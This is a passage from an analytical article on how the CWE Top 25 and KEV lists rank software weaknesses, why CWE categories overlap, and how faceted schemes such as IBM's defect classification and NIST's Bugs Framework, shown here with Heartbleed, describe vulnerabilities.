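The formula counts every CWE number in a record. If a CNA labels a heap overflow with both CWE-122 and its parent, CWE-787, that one vulnerability adds one to the count for each. MITRE removed such parents when it reviewed the mappings, but it describes doing so for only one CNA, which publishes a large number of records. If other CNAs also list both a weakness and its parent, some of their vulnerabilities may still count twice.

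Mell and Gueye add all of the children's records to each parent weakness and remove duplicates. Every heap overflow is by definition an out-of-bounds write, so they argue that a count of out-of-bounds writes that excludes heap overflows is too low. On 2019 data, their method raised the average count per weakness from 88 to 295.

But when Mell and Gueye put these fuller counts into MITRE's formula, broad weaknesses dominated the list. Classes filled 16 of the 25 places, up from eight, although they made up only 29 percent of the weaknesses in view 1003. A broad category naturally collects more records than a narrow one. They therefore propose one list for classes and another for the more specific levels, so that each weakness is ranked only against others of roughly the same breadth.

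Galhardo and colleagues adopted both ideas. Improper Control of Dynamically-Managed Code Resources (CWE-913) tops their list of classes and pillars, although analysts had named it in only three records. The other 185 records counted toward it came from its children, mainly CWE-502, and without them it would have ranked far lower.

### How far a rank depends on the categories

In the earlier invented example, suppose MITRE divides weakness A into ten equally common variants and analysts start to use them. Each variant has about 700 records and an average CVSS score of 6.0. Weakness B, with 701 records and an average of 9.2, now outranks all ten, even though programmers are making the same mistakes as before.

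Some specific weaknesses dropped off the list in 2019, when their more general parents were ranked instead, and had returned by 2025. The classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) was third on the experts' list in 2011 but absent in 2019, when its parent, CWE-119, came first. By 2025 the parent had fallen to 39th and the classic buffer overflow was 11th. The experts had also ranked Missing Authentication for Critical Function (CWE-306) fifth and Missing Authorization sixth in 2011. Both were absent in 2019, when Improper Authentication, which MITRE describes as their parent, came 13th. In 2025 both were back on the list, and Improper Authentication was no longer on it.

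The experts chose the level of detail themselves by removing general entries that overlapped with others. In the data-driven lists, the level depends on which entries exist, which ones analysts use and whether MITRE rolls them up into broader entries. These factors can move the rank of a weakness with common children by well over ten places in a year.

Cross-site scripting ranked first in both 2024 and 2025, so its position did not depend on roll-up. However, it is a single broad web flaw, while CWE divides memory errors into several entries, including five for buffer errors in the top 16. The ranking therefore supports the claim "cross-site scripting is more common than out-of-bounds writing" much better than "web flaws are more common than memory flaws", which requires totals for both families.

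### Uneven reporting

The formula counts only published vulnerabilities. The CVE list generally leaves out flaws that developers fix before release, flaws in online services and flaws in software that an organisation wrote for itself. A weakness that mainly causes these kinds of flaws will therefore rank too low.

Vendors that publish many records also influence the ranking. If one of the largest writes mainly in C, memory errors will be more prominent. MITRE suggests that including severity in the score reduces this bias, but this seems unlikely because severity has so little effect on the list.

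A CNA that concentrates on one kind of product can also affect the ranking. For example, more reports from Wordfence, which specializes in WordPress, could move cross-site scripting up the list without any change in how programmers work. MITRE acknowledges that CNAs with many records may map vulnerabilities to weaknesses in distinctive ways, but it did not compare CNAs individually for the 2025 list.

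The weaknesses researchers find also depend on their tools. Fuzzing, a popular technique, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes, and it is particularly good at exposing memory errors. NULL Pointer Dereference was absent from the 2011 list but ranked 14th in 2019, and MITRE thought the likely reason was more fuzzing.

The ranking is also biased towards coding mistakes and against design flaws. A web application may have dozens of places where cross-site scripting is possible but only one login system. If the login system is badly designed, an attacker may be able to take over the whole application, yet the flaw adds just one record. MITRE mentions an alternative measure that would help, the percentage of products with at least one vulnerability of each kind. This would count a product only once for cross-site scripting, however many such flaws it had.

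The blog Open Source Security (2020) tried to reproduce the 2020 list from the NVD's public data, but it found only 822 records for out-of-bounds writes, fewer than MITRE counted, even after including part of 2020. This is probably because MITRE corrects and rolls up mappings before counting. In 2022 the team warned that the NVD might not adopt all of its corrections, so anyone working from the NVD alone could get different numbers.

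The blog's author also saw no purpose in the severity score and ranked weaknesses by count alone. Given the results of Galhardo and colleagues, this probably changed the ranking very little. Some more elaborate methods probably change it very little too. MITRE reports a correlation of roughly 90 percent between its rankings and those of a George Mason University framework that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability and how much damage would follow. But the framework also multiplies its result by the number of vulnerabilities, so the close agreement is weak evidence that either method measures danger well.

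Adebiyi and Albanese adapted the framework to individual organisations. They argue that a worldwide ranking is of limited use to an administrator whose own machines may have none of the vulnerabilities behind it. Their first metric counts only vulnerabilities that a scanner finds on an organisation's systems. The second also gives more weight to vulnerabilities that are present on many machines. They tried both on seven test machines with 52 different vulnerabilities, which is enough to demonstrate the method but not to show that it prevents attacks. The metrics also suit administrators rather than programmers, since code can't be scanned before it is written.

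### Weaknesses that attackers exploit

MITRE publishes a companion list, the Top 10 KEV Weaknesses, which applies the same formula to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. The 2025 edition covers only 182 records. The ranks below come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), except for CWE-288's place in the main ranking, which comes from the "On the Cusp" list.

| KEV rank | Weakness | KEV records | Rank in main list |
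|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | Use after free (CWE-416) | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | Missing authentication for critical function (CWE-306) | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 11 | 15 |
| 6 | Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | Code injection (CWE-94) | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | Authentication bypass using an alternate path or channel (CWE-288) | 6 | 33 |
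| 9 | Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 7 | 1 |

The second, third and fourth weaknesses on the main list (SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization) are absent. Many of the weaknesses that replace them can let an attacker run commands or code on a server, which MITRE suggests is the kind of result attackers want most. Ease of discovery also matters, because code-scanning tools may find many flaws that nobody exploits.

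Severity has more influence here than in the main list because the counts are close together. Cross-site scripting has seven records but ranks below two weaknesses with six, which must have higher average CVSS scores. Because the counts are also small, a couple of extra records could move a weakness several places.

Absence from KEV also doesn't prove that attackers ignore a weakness. In a cross-site request forgery, the attacker may send the victim a link from outside the affected organisation's network, and the resulting request looks legitimate, so the organisation's monitoring may never notice it. Attacks that slowly use up a system's resources or abuse faulty authorisation can be just as hard to detect. KEV is therefore better evidence that a weakness is dangerous than that it is safe. A team deciding what to fix first should probably give more weight to a high place on the KEV list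 than to one on the Top 25, which is the better guide to the mistakes programmers make often.

### The hardware list

MITRE has a separate list for hardware, the Most Important Hardware Weaknesses. The 2025 edition combined vulnerability data with expert judgement. Researchers built LLM-HyPZ, a tool that uses a language model to find hardware vulnerabilities in CVE data. According to MITRE, their work narrowed the range of candidate weaknesses for the list's working group.

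This division of labour avoids some problems of both earlier methods, because the data can reveal weaknesses the experts might overlook, and the experts can account for flaws that seldom reach a public database. But it also brings back the main drawback of the 2010 and 2011 ballots, since another group of experts might choose a different list from the same candidates.

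## Why categories overlap

Rankings like the Top 25 depend on which entry a mapper chooses for each flaw, and often more than one entry describes the flaw accurately. Designers of classifications usually treat such overlap as a defect. In a 1994 textbook on computer security, Edward Amoroso listed six properties that a taxonomy should have, and John Howard repeated them in a 1997 doctoral thesis on internet security incidents. In 2008 Christey assessed CWE views 700 (Seven Pernicious Kingdoms), 699 (for developers) and 1000 (the full hierarchy) against these properties.

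| Property | Meaning | View 700 | View 699 | View 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | An item in one class belongs in no other | No | No | Yes |
| Exhaustive | The classes together cover every case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unambiguous | The classes are so clear that nobody doubts where an item goes | No | No | Yes |
| Repeatable | Different people put the same item in the same class | No | No | Yes |
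| Accepted | The classes are intuitive enough to win general approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Useful | The classes give insight into the field | No mark | No mark | No mark |

The marks reflect each view's goals more than its results. View 1000 is marked "Yes" for exclusivity, but Christey concedes that this goal "has been difficult to accomplish". The hierarchy still mixed several perspectives. The evidence for repeatability was informal. Two members of the CWE team had often classified an issue the same way, but Christey gives no rate of agreement and adds that the task requires strong technical knowledge. Mappers outside the team often disagree, as the NVD and Red Hat did.

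View 1000 fails only the acceptance test, which is the only test that view 700 passes. This is probably because developers like headings they already know, and those headings come from different ways of looking at a flaw. Christey found examples in Vulncat, a larger taxonomy that Fortify built on the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms. Its heading "Denial of Service" describes a consequence, "Log Forging" describes an attack, and "Buffer Overflow: Off-by-One" describes a chain in which a count that is wrong by one leads to an overflow. If that overflow crashes a server, the flaw also fits under "Denial of Service".

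### Level of abstraction and point of view

The problem of overlapping categories is older than CWE. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Matt Bishop and David Bailey examined the schemes from two 1970s studies of operating systems, RISOS and Protection Analysis, and the later schemes of Carl Landwehr and colleagues and of Taimur Aslam. They argued that one flaw can fall into different classes of the same scheme, depending on the classifier's level of abstraction and point of view. If they are right, greater care won't remove the disagreement, because two careful people can describe the same flaw in different but equally reasonable ways.

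CWE inherited some of this overlap. According to Christey, the top levels of its developers' view borrowed from Landwehr's headings for a flaw's genesis (how it got into the system) and its location. Every flaw has both, so a single tree that uses both as headings has at least two places for each flaw.

The same flaw can have several correct descriptions. For example, the common C function strcpy copies text from one block of memory to another without checking that the text fits. Suppose a program uses it to copy a visitor's name into a space for 20 characters, and the visitor sends 200. In terms of the program's purpose, the flaw is a failure of input validation, because the program accepted an impossible name. In terms of the code, the programmer called a function without meeting its conditions. In terms of memory, the program wrote past the end of a buffer.

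The second description corresponds to "API Abuse", one of the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms. An API is the set of functions that a component offers to other code, and abusing it means breaking the rules for using them. Christey points out that almost any flaw could count as API abuse by this reasoning. The taxonomy does not apply the category that broadly, and it puts the classic buffer overflow under input validation. But it puts "Often Misused: String Management" (CWE-251), which warns about functions that make such overflows possible, under API abuse. Christey could not see a clear reason for the difference.

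### Mistakes, protections, effects and attacks

Christey's team tried to build view 1000 from a single perspective, but the entries came from many sources, and their names still describe different kinds of things. The names below are from MITRE's list of changes in CWE 5.0.

| What the name describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| A mistake | Assigning instead of Comparing (CWE-481), Operator Precedence Logic Error (CWE-783) |
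| A missing or weak protection | Missing Encryption of Sensitive Data (CWE-311), Insufficient Logging (CWE-778) |
| An effect | Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor (CWE-200), Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400) |
| An attack | Cross-Site Request Forgery (CWE-352), Session Fixation (CWE-384) |

A single incident can involve a mistake, a missing protection that would have caught it, an attack and an effect. The four categories describe these aspects rather than separate kinds of flaw, so a mapper can often find an accurate entry in more than one.

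Names matter because some people read nothing else. Christey had seen mappers choose an entry with a vague name that seemed to fit, even though its description clearly did not. In CWE 5.0, MITRE removed popular names from entry titles, including "('Classic Buffer Overflow')" from the end of CWE-120's. *CWE-89* already listed "SQL injection" as an alternate term, with the comment that it is an attack-oriented phrase. But some entries are still named after attacks. MITRE also renamed CWE-91 and CWE-352 in the same release, and they are now "XML Injection" and "Cross-Site Request Forgery".

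### Input validation and SQL injection

Improper Input Validation (CWE-20) causes more confusion than most entries, partly because people use "input validation" in two senses. MITRE's *CWE-20* uses the narrow sense, which is checking whether input meets expectations without changing it. Others also include filtering, which removes dangerous characters, and escaping, which marks them so that the next component treats them as ordinary text. Nearly every SQL injection is a failure of input validation in the broad sense, but many are not in the narrow sense, because valid input such as "O'Neill" can still break a query. Filtering out the apostrophe would make an attack harder, but the program would record the wrong name.

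Checking input is sometimes enough to prevent injection. If a field should hold a numeric ID and the program accepts only the digits 0 to 9, nobody can use that field to inject a command. MITRE therefore lists an SQL injection "through an ID that was supposed to be numeric" among the real examples of CWE-20 (improper input validation). The same flaw is an equally good example of CWE-89 (SQL injection), because a prepared statement would also have stopped it.

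A check can also be present but too weak. In another of MITRE's examples, a program allows only digits and hyphens in a birthday, but an attacker can still send "2009-01-09--". Two hyphens can begin a comment in SQL, so if the program puts this text into a command, the database may ignore the rest of the command, including conditions the programmer added for security. An analyst could blame the check, which should have required the exact form of a date, or the code that built the command.

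Categories can overlap because several protections can prevent the same attack. For SQL injection, MITRE recommends prepared statements, escaping, input validation, database accounts with few privileges and, as a stopgap, an application firewall. It considers escaping and quoting more effective than validation, which it treats as an extra layer of defence. A taxonomy that classified flaws by missing protection could therefore put one SQL injection in several classes. It would also need a new class whenever somebody invented another defence.

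View 1000 treats a missing protection as an earlier link in a chain. In CWE 4.20, MITRE recorded that improper input validation (CWE-20) can precede path traversal (CWE-22), injection in general (CWE-74) and memory buffer errors (CWE-119). Other views in the same version related these weaknesses differently. In view 700, CWE-20 was the parent of CWE-119. View 1008, which arranges weaknesses by architectural concept, placed CWE-20 alongside CWE-89 in a grouping called "Validate Inputs".

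The chain is the most accurate of these, because it allows for injections that involve no validation error and for validation errors that lead to something else. It also lets the editors record other failed protections in the same way, such as improper escaping (CWE-116). But in version 4.20, MITRE linked CWE-20 to the general class CWE-74 rather than to SQL injection (CWE-89), so a reader had to go up two levels from SQL injection to find the connection with input validation. The only possible predecessor MITRE listed for CWE-89 was a missing initialisation of a variable (CWE-456). MITRE revised the relationships of CWE-20 and CWE-89 in CWE 5.0.

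Even with a chain, a mapper must still decide which link to put in a record that will carry only one number. MITRE asks for the root cause, and a missing check often comes first in the sequence, which would favour CWE-20. Yet MITRE discourages the use of CWE-20, and one reason it gives is that the real cause is often a faulty transformation of the input, not a faulty check. It directs mappers to CWE-116 for escaping and CWE-790 for filtering, and suggests narrower entries for real validation errors. This advice helps with "O'Neill", where no check would have been enough, but it doesn't settle the case of the numeric ID, where either repair would work.

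Some flaws are easy to categorize. MITRE describes a shop program that lets a customer order a negative quantity, so the shop credits the customer's account instead of charging it. The arithmetic is correct, and there is nothing to escape or filter. Only a check on the quantity would prevent the flaw, and CWE has a specific entry for failing to validate a quantity (CWE-1284).

### Memory errors

The strcpy example fits at least three entries for memory errors:

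- CWE-119, Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer, covers any reading or writing outside a buffer.
- CWE-120, Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input, describes the check that the programmer left out.
- CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, describes what the program then does to memory.

CWE-119 and CWE-787 overlap because the first contains the second. Every out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) is a buffer error (CWE-119), so a mapper who picks CWE-119 for one is imprecise but not wrong, and an analyst can later add the two counts together under CWE-119.

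CWE-120 (unchecked buffer copy) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) overlap because an unchecked copy that overflows its buffer always writes out of bounds. Out-of-bounds writes can also have other causes, and MITRE has separate entries for several of them, including an incorrect calculation of the buffer's size (CWE-131), access with the wrong length (CWE-805) and use of the source buffer's size instead of the destination's (CWE-806). An analyst who classifies these bugs by the programmer's mistake will choose CWE-120 or one of these entries, while one who classifies them by what happened in memory will choose CWE-787 each time.

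MITRE has treated CWE-120 and CWE-787 as siblings under CWE-119, which hides that one often leads to the other. In version 4.20, MITRE also listed CWE-119 and CWE-120 side by side in View 700, as children of input validation, although CWE-120 is a special case of CWE-119. MITRE changed the relationships of CWE-120 and CWE-787 in CWE 5.0.

The overlap can also extend across the catalogue. One of MITRE's examples of CWE-20 is an exploited browser flaw in which insufficient validation allowed heap corruption. MITRE describes it as a chain from CWE-20 to CWE-787. In view 1000, CWE-20 belongs to the pillar Improper Neutralization and CWE-787 to the pillar Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime. The flaw can therefore count towards either pillar, depending on which weakness the mapper records.

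### Retiring an entry

Some CWE entries overlap with others because their meanings are unclear. MITRE deprecated three of these unclear entries in CWE 5.0, so mappers must no longer use them.

Unchecked Error Condition (CWE-391) combined ideas from three of CWE's founding sources, as MITRE's *CWE-391* explains. Each source had a slightly different weakness in mind:

- In PLOVER, the program never looks at the value that a function returns to report an error. This is now CWE-252.
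- In the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, the program catches an exception, a signal that something has failed, but the code for dealing with it is empty. The program has noticed the error and does nothing about it. CWE-1069 covers this.
- In CLASP, no part of the program catches the exception at all. This is CWE-248.

The name fits the first case best, since a program with an empty handler does check for the error, but analysts used the entry for all three. Christey's 2008 procedure for view 1000 says that an entry involving several behaviours is probably a mislabelled category, and that the editors should split it. CWE-391 had been in the catalogue since July 2006, so it remained there for 18 years after MITRE had a rule that might have led the editors to split it.

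According to MITRE's *CWE-377*, the label "Insecure Temporary File" identified only the affected resource, not the mistake that made the file insecure. Two analysts could therefore agree on the label while thinking of different errors.

The meaning of Insufficient Session Expiration (CWE-613) changed with use. A session is the period during which a website remembers that a user has logged in. MITRE's *CWE-613* traces the entry to an industry classification that covered time limits on inactivity and on the session as a whole. Analysts later used the number for sites that fail to end a session when the user logs out, and sometimes for session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a session identifier that the attacker already knows. They also applied it to non-web sessions. MITRE split the entry instead of widening it. The new entries include CWE-1463, for time limits that are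 too long, and CWE-1464, for sessions that the product does not end properly.

Deprecating an entry removes a bad choice for future mappers but does not correct old records. GCVE's *CWE-377 Insecure Temporary File*, a database page from before the change, lists 200 vulnerabilities under that number. A script could not replace the number automatically because the label does not identify the specific mistake, so somebody would have to read each record again. The same is true of CWE-391, for which MITRE suggests five possible replacements.

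Retired entries also leave outdated links within CWE. In version 5.0, MITRE still lists at least two entries about temporary files as children of CWE-377. Following the full hierarchy upwards from either of them leads to an entry that no longer describes a weakness. The history of CWE-613 suggests that the problem could return, because analysts can start using an entry for something its editors did not intend.

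### The Overlaps relationship

Retiring an entry makes no sense when two entries are both clear and useful. For these, CWE 5.0 has a new relationship called "Overlaps", which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) introduces for the "uncommon case" of overlapping entries. The relationship is symmetric, whereas ChildOf points from the specific entry to the general one and CanPrecede points from cause to result.

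Before the Overlaps link, editors could record an overlap only imprecisely. PeerOf is also symmetric, but it marks two weaknesses as similar, and similar weaknesses need not share any flaws. For instance, reading and writing outside a buffer are similar, yet a particular faulty access may do only one of them. An Overlaps link is a more useful warning to anyone who plans to add the counts for two weaknesses.

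The link between two entries doesn't show how much they overlap. They might share one vulnerability in a thousand or nearly all of them, and the analyst's correction would be very different in each case. The link also doesn't show which entry a mapper should prefer, because it is symmetric, so MITRE would have to put that in the mapping notes. Editors also have to notice an overlap before they can add the link, and it is not encouraging that the number of causal links has grown slowly since 2013.

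MITRE suggests that overlaps are uncommon, but that depends on how the term is defined. If it excludes parent-child pairs and pairs in which one weakness causes the other, few overlaps may remain. The numeric ID example would then not count, because CWE-20 and SQL injection belong to a chain. A mapper who has to choose one number still faces the same choice, whether the editors call the relationship a chain or an overlap.

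### Naming and counting

There is a good case for tolerating overlap. MITRE built CWE so that toolmakers, developers and researchers could talk about the same weaknesses, and they can do this even when categories overlap. A programmer who looks up the strcpy flaw under either CWE-120 or CWE-787 will learn to compare the length of the data with the space available. A scheme without overlap would have to impose one point of view on everybody. View 1000 came closest to attempting this, and Christey expected developers to find it the hardest view to accept. Christey also thought that links between classes would remain useful even if the classes never overlapped. Biologists put humans and dogs in different orders, for example, but the association between the two species is still worth recording.

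Defending CWE as a vocabulary works only for entries with clear meanings. Two analysts using CWE-391 could think they agreed when one meant an error the program never checked for and the other meant an error it caught and ignored. Even judged as a vocabulary, CWE should prevent that confusion, so MITRE was right to retire the entry.

Counting is much less forgiving. Suppose that 1,000 vulnerabilities are out-of-bounds writes, and that 600 of them come from copying data without checking its size. The totals then depend on the mappers' habits:

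| What mappers record | CWE-120 | CWE-787 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing size check where there is one, otherwise the write | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Always the write | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both, where both apply | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The unchecked copy is the leading weakness in the first row and is absent from the second, although the programmers made the same mistakes. An analyst with the data in the third row can correct the sum by subtracting the 600 records that carry both numbers. This correction is impossible with records that carry only one number each, because they do not show which other entries would have fitted.

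Counting at a higher level solves part of the problem. If both entries roll up to CWE-119, the first two habits give the same total of 1,000. But this fails for the browser flaw, because its two possible labels have no common ancestor in view 1000. View 1400 doesn't solve the problem either. It puts each weakness in only one grouping, but a single vulnerability can still match entries in two groupings, such as MITRE's separate ones for input validation and memory safety.

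Overlapping entries are acceptable in a catalogue, but they make counts unreliable when people choose between them differently. Anyone counting weaknesses needs a rule for choosing between accurate entries, such as always recording the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, and has to apply it to every record. CWE's usage labels partly replace such a rule by discouraging the use of some entries. They also affect measured trends. MITRE warns that CWE-20 is not useful for trend analysis, and its fall in the 2025 Top 25 may only mean that more mappers followed the advice not to use it.

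## Describing a weakness by its parts

Faceted classification describes an item by a value on each of several independent axes, or facets. An analyst can record both a mistake and its effect, which reduces the need to choose between accurate entries. The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed the method for books in the 1930s.

Suppose a catalogue of faulty input checks uses three axes with four values each.

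| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with the check | Missing, too lax, too strict, too early |
| What it should check | Length, type, range, format |
| Where the input comes from | Web form, file, network message, database |

These 12 values combine in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. For example, "missing, length, network message" describes a program that never checks the length of the messages it receives. A tree that drew the same distinctions would need 64 entries at the bottom and 20 headings above them. If programs start taking input from a fifth source, the faceted scheme needs one new value, while the tree needs 16 new entries at the bottom. The faceted scheme also makes counting easier, because an analyst can look up every flaw that involves length. A tree divided first by what is wrong with the check would spread those flaws over four branches.

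In a path traversal, an attacker puts ".." in a filename to get out of the intended folder. CWE has eight variants of this weakness, CWE-24 to CWE-31, which cover four arrangements of dots and folder names, first with forward slashes and then with backslashes. Two properties, the arrangement and the type of slash, would be enough to describe all eight. Bojanova, in *Input/Output Check CWEs to BF Classes*, gives the path traversal variants as an example of entries that overlap because they are too detailed.

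### IBM's defect types

IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification (Chillarege et al., 1992) applies facets to software defects in general, not just security flaws. The programmer who corrects a defect assigns it one of eight types, according to what the correction changed: function, interface, checking, assignment, timing, algorithm, documentation, or the way the product was put together. A separate facet records the trigger, the condition that exposed the defect, such as a heavy workload.

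The purpose of classifying defects this way is to monitor a project while it is still running. Fixing a "function" defect requires a change to the design, so these defects should become rarer as a product moves from design into testing. In one pilot project they became more common, a sign that the design was not finished. In another, the product had to work with several other products, but design reviewers found few problems with how it would do so. The reviewers lacked experience in that area, and people who had it then found more defects.

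The pilots show that managers can act on a few well-chosen values, but measuring how much the scheme improves software would require a comparison with similar projects that did not use it. The types are also too broad to explain a vulnerability. For example, a shop that accepts a negative quantity and a server that accepts a false message length would both have "checking" defects.

### Cause, operation and consequence

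The Bugs Framework is a much more detailed scheme for security weaknesses, which Irena Bojanova has led at NIST since 2014. Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, describes every weakness by a cause, an operation and a consequence, written ⟨cause, operation⟩ → consequence. The framework uses ordinary words in strict senses:

- An operation is the smallest piece of code that takes input and can produce or pass on bad data. Reading from memory is an operation, and so is converting a number to another type.
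- A cause is either a bug or a fault. A bug is a defect in the operation itself, such as missing code. A fault is something wrong with what the operation receives: a name, a value, a type, an address or a size.
- A consequence is an error, which becomes a fault in the next weakness, or a final error, which an attacker can exploit.

A vulnerability is a chain that normally begins with a bug, though it can begin with a hardware defect, and ends with a final error. Repairing the bug removes the vulnerability, while correcting a later fault only mitigates it, because the bug remains and may start another chain.

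Some chains have a single link. In one of Bojanova's descriptions of SQL injection, ⟨Missing Code, Validate⟩ → Query Injection, the bug leads directly to the final error.

Bojanova groups operations into classes by phase of execution, and each operation belongs to only one class. A weakness in the operation "Read", for instance, always belongs to the class Memory Use. Further details go into attributes. CWE has separate entries for stack and heap overflows, while the framework uses the same triple for both and records the location as an attribute.

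### Heartbleed

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. To check that a connection is still alive, one computer can send another a short "heartbeat" message and state its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to the message in the other computer's memory, up to 64 KB at a time. This could include passwords and private encryption keys.

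In Bojanova's notation, the main chain has three weaknesses:

1. ⟨Missing Code, Verify⟩ → Inconsistent Value. OpenSSL never compares the stated length with the amount of data that arrived.
2. ⟨Wrong Size, Reposition⟩ → Overbound Pointer. The copying function uses the false length to decide how far to move through the message, so its pointer passes the end.
3. ⟨Overbound Pointer, Read⟩ → Buffer Over-Read. The function reads the memory it finds there.

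The result is a failure called Information Exposure. Each consequence becomes the next cause, sometimes under a more specific name, as when "Inconsistent Value" becomes "Wrong Size". NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* adds attributes, including the data's source (a network) and the memory's location (the heap), and gives the files and line numbers where the check was missing.

Bojanova's 2024 account has a second chain of one weakness, ⟨Missing Code, Clear⟩ → Not Cleared Object. Software had left sensitive data in memory after using it, so the over-read could expose it. According to Bojanova, repairing either bug would have prevented the exposure. That seems too strong for the second bug, because an over-read can also reach data that a program is still using and can't yet clear. OpenSSL's developers repaired the first bug by making the program ignore any heartbeat whose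 stated length did not fit the data.

The NVD assigned Heartbleed to CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read. Bojanova objects that this label covers reads before the start of a buffer as well as reads past the end, and that it describes the last step of the chain instead of the missing check. A developer who has only the label knows what happened in memory but not what to repair.

The first objection applies to the NVD's short list of weaknesses rather than to the full catalogue, which has a more exact entry, Buffer Over-read (CWE-126). MITRE's examples describe Heartbleed as a chain in which a mishandled length (CWE-130) leads to CWE-126. CWE can therefore express most of what matters here, but an analyst who enters only one number leaves out the chain. The framework includes the whole chain in the description.

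### Coverage and agreement

On 20 June 2024, the framework's classes covered 289 of CWE's 938 weaknesses, or 31 percent.

| Group of classes | What the operations do | CWE entries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Input/output check | Check and correct data | 157 |
| Memory | Manage memory, and read and write it | 60 |
| Data type | Declare, name, convert and calculate | 72 |
| None yet | | 649 |

The share of vulnerabilities is higher because injection and memory errors are so common. Bojanova counted 118,375 CVE Records that match the framework, which she puts at 64 percent of those with a CWE number in the NVD. The match depends on the CWE number, so any mistake in the NVD's label carries over into the count. A match means only that the framework has terms for the final error, and the rest of the chain may not have been worked out.

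Bojanova's *BF Taxons API*, which describes the current taxonomy, still includes only the weakness groups in the table. Slides by Bojanova (2023) also list cryptography, random numbers, access control, control flow and concurrency. NIST lists a 2017 talk on cryptography classes, so some of this work is years old. Without these additional groups, the framework has no class for Missing Authorization, fourth in the 2025 Top 25, or for the repeated nonce in CVE-2026-26014. The "complete" coverage of weakness types that Bojanova says the framework guarantees is therefore still a goal.

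Nobody seems to have published a test of whether independent users reach the same description of a vulnerability. This is a serious gap because disagreement between mappers is one of the main problems the framework is supposed to solve.

Bojanova argues that the notation is precise because of its design. It has an LL(1) grammar, which means a program can parse a description from left to right by looking only one symbol ahead. This guarantees that each description has only one structure, though a vulnerability may still have more than one description.

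Bojanova describes SQL injection in one place with the operation "Validate", which checks the form of the input, and in another with "Sanitize", which changes the input to make it safe. The notation allows both. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the flaw with the numeric ID, which either repair would fix, just as they could disagree about its CWE number. They would at least agree on the class, since both operations belong to Data Validation.

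The project's own descriptions have also changed. Bojanova, Black and colleagues (2016), in *The Bugs Framework (BF)*, described Heartbleed as a faulty check that led to "too much data", followed by a read past the end of an array. They did not treat the movement of the pointer as a separate step. Such revisions are normal in a young scheme, but they make old and new descriptions hard to compare unless somebody rewrites the old ones.

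In *Formal Vulnerability Classifications Platform*, Bojanova (2026) plans to have AI agents write the descriptions and check them against the formal language. The check could reject a description that makes no sense, but it would miss a well-formed description of the wrong bug, so the agents would also need to be tested against answers that people had agreed on independently.

### Dimensions in CWE 5.0

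MITRE has taken CWE part of the way towards facets. Until CWE 5.0, entries had no separate fields for dimensions such as behaviour and resource, so a program could not look up which resource an entry was about. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026), which covers version 7.3 of the data format, mentions these dimensions only in its definitions of the abstraction levels, where the number of dimensions helps to distinguish a class from a base or variant.

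MITRE added the Dimensions element for this purpose in Schema 8.0, the format for CWE 5.0. Editors can use it both on entries and on the links between them. CWE-1284, the entry for the shop that accepts a negative quantity, is a good example. Read in the same way as MITRE's other examples, its name and that of its parent give roughly these values:

| Dimension | Improper Input Validation (CWE-20) | Improper Validation of Specified Quantity in Input (CWE-1284) |
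|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Validation | Validation |
| Property of the behaviour | Improper | Improper |
| Resource | Input | A quantity in the input |
| Technology | Any | Any |
| Language | Any | Any |

CWE-1284 and CWE-20 differ only in the resource, so the link between them would be labeled with the dimension "resource". The old link showed only that CWE-1284 was a child of CWE-20, and readers had to work out why.

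Dimensions can also describe causal links between weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-1284*, from version 4.20, can precede CWE-789, in which a program allocates far too much memory. From the first weakness to the second, the behaviour changes from validating to allocating, and the resource from a quantity to memory. This is close to two steps of a Bugs Framework chain, although CWE does not require the result of the first step to match the cause of the second.

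Editors still have to decide how to divide a weakness into parts. One editor might treat a quantity as a resource, as in the table, while another might treat it as a property of the input, which would change the dimension on the link. A program could find every entry about validation, regardless of its place in the hierarchy, only if editors made these choices consistently.

Dimensions also describe the CWE entry rather than the vulnerability. If CWE lacks an entry for a flaw, a mapper can't describe it by combining "validation", "improper" and a new kind of resource, and still has to choose an existing number. The new field is far from universal. Among the entries numbered below 70, MITRE records a change to Dimensions in CWE 5.0 only for CWE-20.

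### Costs and uses

Many combinations of values from different axes are meaningless. The Bugs Framework's Memory Use class has 13 causes, four operations and nine consequences, which makes 468 possible triples. One is ⟨Wrong Size, Write⟩ → Buffer Over-Read, in which a write to memory results in a faulty read. Four of the nine consequences are possible with only one operation each, which alone rules out 156 triples, a third of the total. Bojanova therefore gives each class a table of the combinations that make sense. Someone has to write and maintain these tables, which offsets some of the work saved by not listing every weakness separately.

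Describing weaknesses by their parts is also harder to learn. NIST's *BF Tool APP Tutorial* asks users to review the framework's security concepts and both of its vulnerability models before they start on Heartbleed. Some of the distinctions are subtle. "Validation" checks the form of data and "verification" checks its meaning, but a passage in Bojanova's 2024 guide puts the operation "Verify" under Data Validation.

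Describing a full chain also takes more evidence than assigning a single label, because an analyst usually needs to see the faulty code, and preferably the fix. Through the NVD, Bojanova could find fixes on GitHub for at most 10,275 (under 9 percent) of the 118,375 records that match the framework. Other sources would add to that number.

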